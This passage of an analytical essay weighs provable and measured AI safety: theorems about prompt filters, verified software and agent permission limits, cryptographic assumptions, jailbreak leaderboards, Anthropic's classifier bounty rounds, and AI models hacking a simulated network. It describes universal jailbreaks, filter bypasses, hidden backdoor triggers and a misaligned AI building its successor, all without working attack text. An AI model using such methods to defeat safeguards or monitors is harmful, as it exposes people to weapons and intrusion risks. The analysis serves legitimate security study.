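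These theorems don't rule out changing the model itself. A developer might train it to refuse any harmful request it finds inside a puzzle. A monitor that reads the model's internals might detect the request after the model has solved the puzzle. The theorem on prompts also doesn't cover a filter with about as much computing power as the model. Whether any of these defences would work is an open question.

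Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. That conclusion goes further than their proof, which compares how long a filter and a model can compute on a single prompt and has no bearing on how a company should divide its research budget. The proof better supports their other recommendation, that auditors should have access to a model's internals, because it identifies something outsiders cannot do without that access.

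### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a result that sounds much broader. Its scientist Apostol Vassilev had adapted Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that if a set of rules is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some true statements cannot be proved from it. According to NIST, Vassilev's proof implies that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

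Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats a system's guardrails as a program that accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of it. He argues that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. He then considers statements of the form "every program that prints x is longer than n bits," where x is a forbidden prompt.

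Suppose the checker could confirm, for some forbidden prompt x, that no program of a million bits or fewer prints x. Someone could then write a program that searches all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms a statement of this kind, and then prints the x in that statement. Besides its fixed instructions, the program would need to store only the number one million, which takes 20 bits, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. Yet it would print x, contradicting the statement the checker confirmed. The checker therefore can't confirm any such statement, even though infinitely many of them are true, because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer and each prints at most one prompt.

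The reasoning is sound, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin used it in the 1970s, but it does not prove Vassilev's conclusion that some prompt will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, as would one that accepted only a hundred approved questions with approved answers. The theorem holds for both, since neither could confirm Vassilev's statements about program length, but no attack gets past either. His conclusion may still be true of chatbots that accept free text, but the evidence for that is the long record of jailbreaks.

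Even a valid proof that a bad prompt exists would not show how hard the prompt is to find, which matters most for security. Vassilev points out that his proof does not tell attackers how to find one. He also notes that real models limit the length of prompts, but that the limit is far too large for anyone to test every prompt within it.

He advises red teams to keep searching for new adversarial prompts, developers to keep updating the guardrails to block them, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on Gödel, and it amounts to a security standard without a cryptographic guarantee. It also assumes that the organisation will be able to recover, an assumption Yudkowsky rejects for superintelligence.

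*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends this style of argument to an AI's behaviour as a whole. It draws on Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. It then argues that using a more capable AI as the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because that AI would also have to be verified.

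Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works on every program, but engineers only need one that works on the program they plan to use. For example, they can prove that a pocket calculator's software always stops, even though no procedure can determine this for all software. If a design is too complicated to verify, they can write a simpler one. Developers of language models have much less freedom to do this, because the complexity comes from training and they have no simpler design that performs as well.

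### Whether safe systems are too rare to find or too hard to check

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims to have proved that machine learning cannot produce safe, highly capable AI. One of his theorems is that the set of safe neural networks has *measure zero*. We can treat a network's internal numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with millions or billions of dimensions. A set of points in that space has measure zero if it takes up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. If he is right, a network picked at random would have zero probability of being safe.

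Yao's proof sketch starts from the border between the safe and unsafe regions, which is infinitely thin. He then argues that a tiny change to a network can always push it from safe to unsafe, but this is true only of networks on the border. If a network's outputs stay well away from anything harmful, a small enough change to its parameters will leave it safe. The safe region around it therefore has some volume, just as a disc has area even though its edge has none.

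In his own experiment, he generated 50,000 simple linear policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, his threshold for safety. Random sampling would have found none if safe policies had measure zero. But a 1% hazard is not very safe, and these policies were simple, so the experiment provides little evidence about large models either way.

Even if Yao had proved that safe networks are rare, that would not settle whether developers can build one, because they do not choose networks at random. He calculates that a system that gives a yes-or-no answer to each of m possible inputs can behave in 2^m ways. If the inputs are n bits long, m is 2^n, so if only one of those ways is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 2^(2^n), or about 1 in 10^308 for n = 10. But a circuit that adds two five-bit numbers also takes ten bits of input, so correctly computing one binary digit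 of the sum is an equally rare behaviour, and engineers build adding circuits without difficulty. Training also moves a network towards a better score, though whether that leads to safe behaviour depends on what the score rewards, which Pope and his critics dispute.

Yao also proves that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is *coNP-complete*. For such problems, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no, but no known fast method can always confirm a yes. A fast method for one coNP-complete problem would lead to fast methods for thousands of others, and most computer scientists doubt that any exist.

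This difficulty concerns the hardest cases, so a checker could still work quickly on most systems people build and return no answer for the rest. Yao replies that worst cases are what matter for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong aims will search for them. That reply confuses two kinds of worst case. A hostile AI might search for the situation in which its safeguards fail, but the theorem concerns the system that is hardest to check, and developers can avoid building such systems. They would lose that advantage if a misaligned AI designed its own successor, or if a dishonest employee hid a secret trigger in a model. Yao points out that cryptography can make such a trigger practically impossible to detect.

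Yao argues that checking a system remains difficult even when people tolerate a few failures, but his theorem covers only tolerances below the system's lowest possible nonzero failure rate. If a system takes 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, failing on just one of them gives a failure rate of 1 in 2^100, or about 8 × 10^-31. A tolerance below that allows no failures. Yao thinks high-stakes AI needs a failure rate below 10^-9, and he counts that figure among the tolerances for which checking is intractable. But the theorem does not cover 10^-9 in this example, because it is about 10^21 times larger than the theorem's limit, and the limit falls further as inputs get longer.

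Testers could check a tolerance of 10^-9 by running about three billion independent trials without a failure, using the same arithmetic as for aircraft. This would be expensive but feasible for short tasks. The theorem is more relevant to a security standard, because sampling cannot rule out a bad input that somebody could find.

The same paper includes a simpler, more useful calculation. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails on one in a billion will fail about every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year.

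### Proofs about software and permissions

Engineers have had the most success with proofs when they could choose a system they can analyse and a property they can state precisely. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used the model Claude to write proofs about 123 widely used open-source software libraries. A computer can check each proof line by line, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Few projects used to attempt such work because it took experts so long. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

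The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude proved that 239 of the project's small test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes.

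A 64-megabyte file has about 500 million bits, so these test programs have around 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, compared with 2^8000 for Yudkowsky's imaginary program. No amount of fuzzing could cover all of them, but the proofs do. If the proofs are correct, no input will crash the programs, however cleverly an attacker searches for one, and no measured failure rate can provide that security.

The guarantee is narrow, however. It applies to the libraries only as the test programs use them, and another program might call them differently. It assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a real machine may differ from the model. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a library giving a wrong answer without crashing. The proofs are about ordinary software that people wrote, and they establish nothing about how Claude behaves.

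Engineers can nonetheless use similar methods to limit what a language model can do. Many companies now use models as *agents*, which take actions through software tools as well as answering questions. Suppose that a company lets an agent buy office supplies, and that a separate payment program refuses any purchase that would take the day's total above $500. In Villa and colleagues' security game, the test φ of acceptable results can then be

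φ = 1 if the day's spending is at most $500, and 0 otherwise

An attacker who writes every email and web page the agent reads, or even takes complete control of the agent, can still waste $500 a day but cannot exceed that limit, as long as the payment program is correct and the agent has no other way to pay. For this one kind of harm, the guarantee is as strong as those in cryptography, and the engineers do not need to understand the model to get it.

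Several permitted actions can also combine to do harm. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files by email. Computer scientists have a strict requirement that rules this out, called *noninterference*: if only the confidential files change, nothing that leaves the company may change. An agent that has never seen the files meets the requirement, and so does one that loses access to email as soon as it opens a file. But neither can use a customer's file to answer that customer's question. If engineers make an exception for this, they have to work out what else it would allow.

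*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies hard limits to machinery. In its example, the AI in a self-driving car has no direct connection to the steering or the brakes. It sends its commands to a separate controller, which checks each one against a list of rules and corrects any that break a rule. If a command would turn the car more sharply than is safe at its speed, the controller turns the wheel only as far as the rules allow. The program that makes the corrections keeps no record of earlier commands and accepts a limited range of inputs, which makes it simple enough for engineers to verify completely.

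Wang and colleagues want to guarantee that for every state s of the car and every command c that the AI might send,

corrected(c, s) is in the set of commands acceptable in state s

This is a security standard because "every" includes the commands that a hostile AI would pick. Silence rightly counts as a command too, since a car heading for a wall can still crash after its AI stops steering.

The proof assumes that the AI runs on a separate machine, that it cannot physically attack the hardware, and that people can write an adequate set of rules. The assumption about rules leaves out much of the difficulty. A maximum steering angle is easy to calculate, but a rule against hitting pedestrians requires a way to recognise them, usually another trained network that also makes mistakes.

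Large companies have become interested in such guarantees. Knight (2026), in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*, reports that Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, claims proofs from a system named AWS Greenlight can verify how AI agents behave. Such a proof can cover only behaviour that somebody has managed to define.

### Why "harmless" resists definition

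A program can measure spending limits, steering angles and crashes. Developers would most like to prove that a model never does anything harmful, but neither Villa and colleagues nor Carlini could supply a φ for that.

Harm often depends on facts that are not in the text. Vassilev gives the example of a user who asks how people break the encryption systems that banks use. The user might want a history of such attacks, an academic discussion of cryptography, or instructions for robbing a bank. Likewise, a nurse may ask which dose of a drug is lethal to protect a patient, and a poisoner may ask in the same words. A function always gives the same output for the same input, so if φ receives only the prompt and the answer, it must classify both conversations the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them. More information about users would help, but attackers can lie about who they are.

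The harm of an output, such as a business plan, may also depend on what happens afterwards. Ball and colleagues conclude that the only way to judge an output's harm is ultimately to carry it out in the world. A filter has to decide before that happens, so it cannot use this test. Several answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination, and a φ that examines one answer at a time will miss this.

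People also disagree about what counts as harm. Vassilev says that no universal definition of good and bad behaviour exists, so he defines security relative to whatever policy the organisation running the AI has chosen. Yao adds that if a system must avoid everything that anyone considers unsafe, there may be nothing left for it to do. One person may think it dangerous for a chatbot to discuss drug doses, while another may think it dangerous to withhold the information from someone who will take the drug anyway, and the chatbot has to do one or the other.

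Developers can replace φ with a trained classifier and measure or limit how often it rejects a model's answers. But the result would then be about how the classifier labels answers, not whether they are harmful, and an attacker could look for harmful answers that it accepts. Developers can also choose a harm narrow enough to define, such as printing any number from a list of customers' credit cards. The guarantee would not cover a model that spelled the numbers out in words unless the definition included that.

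### When the assumptions behind a proof are wrong

Wang and colleagues want their car to be safe even from an AI with infinite intelligence and the worst possible intentions. The controller accepts only rules with a valid digital signature, to stop such an AI from replacing them. Nobody should be able to produce that signature without a secret key. They write that cryptographic guarantees hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level", as long as the underlying assumptions are valid and the keys stay secret.

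With that proviso the claim is true, but it is easy to misread. They also say that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cipher only by trying every key. For a 256-bit key, they calculate that this would take about 6 × 10^47 years, even if everyone on Earth contributed a powerful computer. The calculation is correct for an attacker with no better method than guessing. But the absence of a better method is a hardness assumption, and an infinitely intelligent AI would know whether it holds. The signature systems they suggest include RSA, which a large quantum computer could break without trying every key.

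Their formal proof also assumes that two different files never have the same hash, but some must, as with MD5. The usual assumption is only that nobody can find such a pair with the computing power available. With that assumption instead, the proof would probably still work against an AI with limited computing power, but not against one with unlimited computing power.

In late 2026, AI gave people new reasons to examine hardness assumptions. On 30 November, Anthropic published results about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, that one of its models had found. Several new ciphers depend on lattice problems being hard to solve, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given point. Governments and companies are adopting these ciphers because future quantum computers should not be able to break them. Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA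 for signatures, use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure. This structure makes the standards more efficient but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

The model found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. If the number of repeated components is fixed, the running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each component. Researchers had expected something closer to 2^n. For n = 1,024, ignoring constant factors, 2^n is 2^1024, while n^(log₂ n) is 1,024^10, or 2^100.

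This comparison shows how the formulas grow, not how many operations it would take to break a real cipher. NIST's standards keep n at 256 and get extra security by adding components, which makes the new algorithm much slower. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts whom Anthropic had briefed, concludes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly fewer. Ryan, a security researcher at the company Trail of Bits, likewise states in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

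CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether the improvements will threaten practical systems. It regards another part of Anthropic's work as good news, because the model found no better attack on lattices without the repeating structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind those lattices. When a capable search fails to break an assumption, that is evidence for the assumption.

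The way news of the attack leaked shows how an assumption can fail while the cryptography holds. According to an account by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title on social media. This kept the title secret but would let him prove later that he had known it. Somebody then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until a guess produced the same hash. Nobody had broken the hash function, but Hoskinson had wrongly assumed that the title was too hard to guess.

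A month earlier, an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), on which researchers had based many proofs that problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns logical puzzles in which the solver must find values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions. It states that, in the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the model's algorithm would beat trying every possibility only on puzzles with at least 2^131071 variables, more than any computer could store. Every proof that relied on the hypothesis has lost its premise, but nobody can yet solve practical puzzles any faster. CIRG mentions that researchers have already used the result to devise slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, and that these attacks run on ordinary computers.

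Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government about weaknesses they have not published. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency has said the unpublished discoveries concern cryptography now in use and are separate from the lattice work. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other technology firms have joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to the new ciphers.

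None of this contradicts Wang and colleagues, because a true assumption holds however clever the attacker is. But people believe these assumptions mainly because experts have tried for decades to refute them and failed. Those failures are good evidence that people will not break a cipher soon, though they are weaker evidence about the adversary Wang and colleagues have in mind, an AI much better at mathematics than those experts.

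Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out how doubts of this kind affect a very small risk in their paper *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they applied to the safety of particle physics experiments. An argument that a disaster is extremely unlikely may itself be mistaken, and the total risk has to include that possibility:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

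Suppose that a proof puts the risk from an AI system at 10^-9. There is a 0.1% chance that one of its premises is false, and in that case the risk is 1%. The total is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-5

The proof therefore supports a risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times its stated figure. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the proof is wrong, so a stronger version of the same proof would hardly help:

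| Risk if the proof is sound | Chance of a false premise | Risk if a premise is false | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 0.1% | 1% | about 10^-5 |
| 2^-128 | 0.1% | 1% | about 10^-5 |
| 10^-9 | 0.01% | 1% | about 10^-6 |
| 10^-9 | 0.1% | 0.01% | about 10^-7 |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and it looks too low for a new argument about AI. Vassilev's theorem does not support his conclusion about prompts, Yao's proof sketch mistakenly treats a region and its border as the same thing, and Wang and colleagues assume something false about hashes. Computer checking, as in the work on the 123 libraries, can remove nearly all mistakes in the reasoning, but it cannot show whether a real processor matches its mathematical model or whether the rules for a car are adequate.

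The table's last row shows the value of a second safeguard that still works when the proof fails. CIRG similarly encourages hybrid cryptographic systems that combine ciphers based on different mathematics, and designs that let engineers replace a broken cipher quickly. If two proofs each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false premise, the chance of both failing would be one in a million, and the total risk in the example would fall to about 10^-8. But proofs may not fail independently, since one discovery can undermine many at once, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did.

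## How well safeguards hold against people trying to break them

Nobody can define every harmful answer, so nobody can prove that a chatbot will never help someone make a weapon. Developers instead rely on several layers of protection: they train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and sometimes monitor its internal activity as it writes. Everyone agrees that these safeguards face an adversary, because criminals, terrorists and people doing it for fun all try to jailbreak chatbots. Researchers can therefore measure security fairly directly, by attacking a model and recording how much money, time or skill it takes to succeed.

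Developers worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most harmful requests in a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic explain why in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs detailed, reliable help with nearly all of them. An occasional harmful answer is little use to that person, but a universal jailbreak effectively removes the safeguards.

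### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of four companies' flagship models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that could combine them into more than 100 million different attacks. They ran 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced attacker had put together by hand. The attacks were attempts to get help with chemical, biological, and radiological or nuclear weapons, with explosives, and with breaking into computers.

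The team tested attacks in stages because trying every attack on every request would have been impractical. Each attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a subject, then on at least half of another 24. The team then tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in that subject and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% of them as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
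|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The tests ran in two separate weeks and the models had slightly different settings, but these differences are far too small to explain such a large gap.

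The exact prices depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for cyberattacks with Grok, which is the team's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who started from nothing and wanted to confirm that the jailbreak was reliable would spend about $206, or $954 without a quick first test to screen out bad candidates. Calculated the same way as the $206 figure, the cost of breaking Gemini is between $307 and $581 in the four subjects other than biology. The models rank in the same order under every method the team tried.

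The expert's attacks were more productive than the random ones, but they worked best on the same models and subjects, so skill did not reveal a different kind of weakness. No random attack gave universal help with biology on any of the four models. The expert had found ten biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, although the new version was at least as weak in most other subjects. SpaceXAI may have concentrated on biology, in which case the remaining weaknesses partly reflect its priorities.

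FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on these attacks. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of them reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is deliberately modest, and developers can meet it with defences that competitors have already described publicly and deployed. FAR.AI stresses that failing shows a model's protection is behind the state of the art, but that a model can pass without being secure. In July, two of the four models did not meet the standard.

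### What "held" means

Claude and GPT blocked all 1,500 attacks tried on each model, but those attacks are a very small part of even FAR.AI's own collection. After a perfect record over 1,000 tests, up to about 3 in 1,000 random attacks could still work. The $14,200 figure is based on this limit and estimates the least that an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a working attack, if those tools can find one.

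All the attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a refusal, change the attack and try again. By October 2025, researchers had shown that defences tested only against fixed attacks often failed against attackers who adapted. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost much more to run, but note that such attacks can succeed against strong models where fixed attacks stop making progress. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an adaptive attacker would need more or less than $14,200 to break Claude or GPT.

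The grading could also have hidden some successes. People checked 600 answers and found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the graders missed the same share everywhere, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only 69% and would not count as universal. The totals for Gemini and Grok are therefore probably too low. This is less worrying for Claude and GPT, because people found no successful jailbreaks in the 200 answers they checked from earlier Claude and GPT models.

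How well a model resists attacks also depends on the filters and monitors around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. These figures count only refusals by the model itself. Either OpenAI's attacks were much harder than FAR.AI's, or filters and monitors accounted for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to FAR.AI's attacks.

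Newer models still fail sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI security, gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical weapon. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have even odds after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second:

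1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 51%

1 − (1 − 0.057)^12 ≈ 51%

The calculation shows why a refusal rate of 98.6% means little on its own, since an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying until the developer closes the account. However, real attempts are not independent, and one bad answer falls far short of a universal jailbreak.

### Anthropic's tests of its filters

Anthropic has published results from several rounds of attacks on its own filters. In the earliest, Sharma and colleagues protected a Claude model with filters trained on examples that another language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They invited 405 people to break the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions with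 even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

One participant appeared to succeed only because a software error let a little text through after the filter had flagged it. As with the banks that Anderson and Needham described, the error was in the system around the defence.

That prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A filter can block all misuse by refusing every request, so a test needs to report both how many harmful requests it lets through and how many harmless ones it refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December 2026 that scores many models on how well they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Anthropic's improved filters of 2025 refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased compute use by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared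 with 14% without the filters.

People eventually broke filters of this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports on further rounds of testing with eight questions. An attack counted as a serious breach if it got detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Filters | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
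|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme; experts outside it found some |

The 2025 design had one serious breach per 53,000 attack queries, which is more than 99.99% reliability under deliberate attack. But a universal jailbreak can be reused, so anyone who had one of the four could get dangerous answers almost every time. The average over everyone's attempts is therefore a poor measure of the danger from that person.

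There were also too few breaches for fine comparisons. If the second system had been no better than the first, 226,000 queries would have produced about four breaches on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The cheaper version had almost the same breach rate as the second, yet attackers needed less time to find its flaws. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the rewards by then.

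Its final version combines filters with a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak. The system flagged only 500 in every million ordinary requests, while the 2025 filters had refused an extra 3,800 per million. It also used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single filter in the table's second row. This is the most encouraging result in the series, because security improved while the burden on ordinary users fell. There is still reason for caution, because experts broke the two-stage version where the bounty hunters had failed, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

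The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has seen the same trend across companies. Computer Weekly reported that, according to the institute's December 2025 findings, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and that protection varied between companies.

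The hours needed to break a safeguard are an imperfect measure, since they depend on who is attacking and with what tools. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk *State of Jailbreaks* uses them too, but calls them a "pretty rough metric". Still, they show that developers can make attacks many times harder, and that safeguards remain far from the standards of cryptography, where a system that could be broken in several hours would be unacceptable.

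### Setting a price on attacks

The tests suggest a standard stricter than a low failure rate but much weaker than a cryptographic proof. A developer could aim to make a successful attack require more resources than the likely attackers have. Manufacturers similarly rate safes by how long they resist attack, such as 30 minutes against an expert with power tools. Any safe can be opened eventually, but a jeweller can choose one to suit the value of the diamonds and the time the police take to arrive.

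For AI, the right price depends on the possible harm as well as on the attackers' budgets. If a jailbreak costs C, a rough estimate of the yearly harm is

expected harm = N(C) × q × H

Here N(C) is the number of people each year who would pay C to misuse the model, q is the chance that its help lets a given person succeed, and H is the harm each success causes. Suppose that 1,000 people would pay $58 but only ten would pay $14,200, and that q is 1 in 10,000. Raising the price from $58 to $14,200 then cuts the expected number of successes from one every ten years to one every thousand years.

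If each success is a computer break-in that costs its victim $1 million, the expected loss falls from $100,000 a year to $1,000, which most people would probably accept. If each success is an epidemic that kills a million people, expected deaths fall from 100,000 a year to 1,000, which few people would accept. The same safeguard would therefore be good enough against the break-ins but not nearly good enough against the epidemics. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of N or q for biological weapons, which is a serious practical weakness of this approach.

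Companies have similarly started to grade jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under the proposal, a jailbreak would be scored by the capability it gives an attacker, the range of tasks it covers and how easy it is to use. Software engineers have long graded ordinary security flaws this way to decide which to fix first.

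A standard based on how much an attack costs is feasible even though a perfect filter may not be. The theorem that a filter much weaker than its model must miss some attacks on some models does not rule out making attacks on a particular model expensive. Developers can do this by detecting attackers as well as by improving filters. FAR.AI's estimates include what a developer charges for using the model, but not the risk of being caught. Testing 330 attacks on eight requests each would take more than 2,600 requests for help with weapons or hacking, which ought to attract attention. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk.

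Developers can also shorten how long a jailbreak is useful. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. This makes a reporting system a cheap security measure. Someone who pays $14,200 for a jailbreak gets much less for the money if it lasts a day than if it lasts a year.

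No company controls the price alone, however. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try another model, so if several models are capable enough to help,

price of dangerous help = the lowest price among those models

In FAR.AI's random tests, the weakest case was Grok, at $58. FAR.AI had found an even weaker case in May 2026. According to its *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time, and a public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged. Anthropic's filters do little to stop an attacker who can get equally good help from DeepSeek's model. The filters matter most while Anthropic's models can do dangerous things that less protected models cannot.

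Jailbreaks sometimes make a model's help less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This makes a jailbreak less useful to an attacker, who gets unreliable instructions and may not be able to tell. Developers should not count on this loss of accuracy, though, because Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

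### When AI makes attacks cheap

Prices change when the cost of the underlying work changes, and AI is making skilled work much cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, describes a test of how well models can break into a simulated company network with strong security controls. An earlier simulation, which an AI first beat in April, was small and weakly defended. This time the institute did not plant a way in, and experts reviewed the network's security design.

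GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test made the attack easier in some important ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. No security staff were watching the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder within five hours. The $168 is therefore what a break-in costs someone with an unrestricted model and an unguarded target, and it doesn't measure how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

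It does show how much depends on them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a universal jailbreak for such a model cost $14,200 and that each break-in then cost $168. The average price per victim for an attacker with n targets would be

(14,200 + 168n) / n

A single break-in would cost $14,368. A hundred would cost $310 each, and the cost per break-in would approach $168 as the number of targets grew. A safeguard that protects one company very well may therefore do little against a criminal who attacks many, unless the developer notices and fixes the jailbreak after the first few break-ins.

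The speed of the change is a bigger problem for setting a standard. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July, failed to break into the network in every attempt. By December, a newer model could do it for less than the price of a good pair of shoes. A company that had measured the cost of an attack in July could have had an estimate that was far too high by December, even with a generous safety margin.

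Cryptographers choose keys long enough to stay secure as computing gets cheaper. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, a 128-bit key would be about as hard to guess as a 118-bit key is now, since 2^10 = 1,024, and guessing it would still be infeasible. The same drop would cut the cost of a $14,200 jailbreak to $14.20. Nobody knows a way to make a chatbot's safeguards a thousand times harder to break that is as easy as lengthening a key.

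AI can reduce the work needed for jailbreaks as well as break-ins. FAR.AI's search was already largely automatic, and the experts who defeated Anthropic's two-stage filters used automated tools. If an AI can do a hundred hours of a skilled attacker's work overnight, a safeguard that lasts a hundred hours against people no longer offers much protection. Evaluators will need to test safeguards against attackers who have the best AI available, instead of measuring a safeguard's strength in hours of human work.

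Defenders can use the same tools, often earlier. Timm and colleagues suggest generating millions of attacks to improve safeguards, and point out that weaknesses that are easy to find automatically are also easy to patch. A company could pay a few hundred dollars to have an AI attack its network before a criminal does. This may well favour defenders who act quickly, but many organisations take months to fix weaknesses they already know about. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

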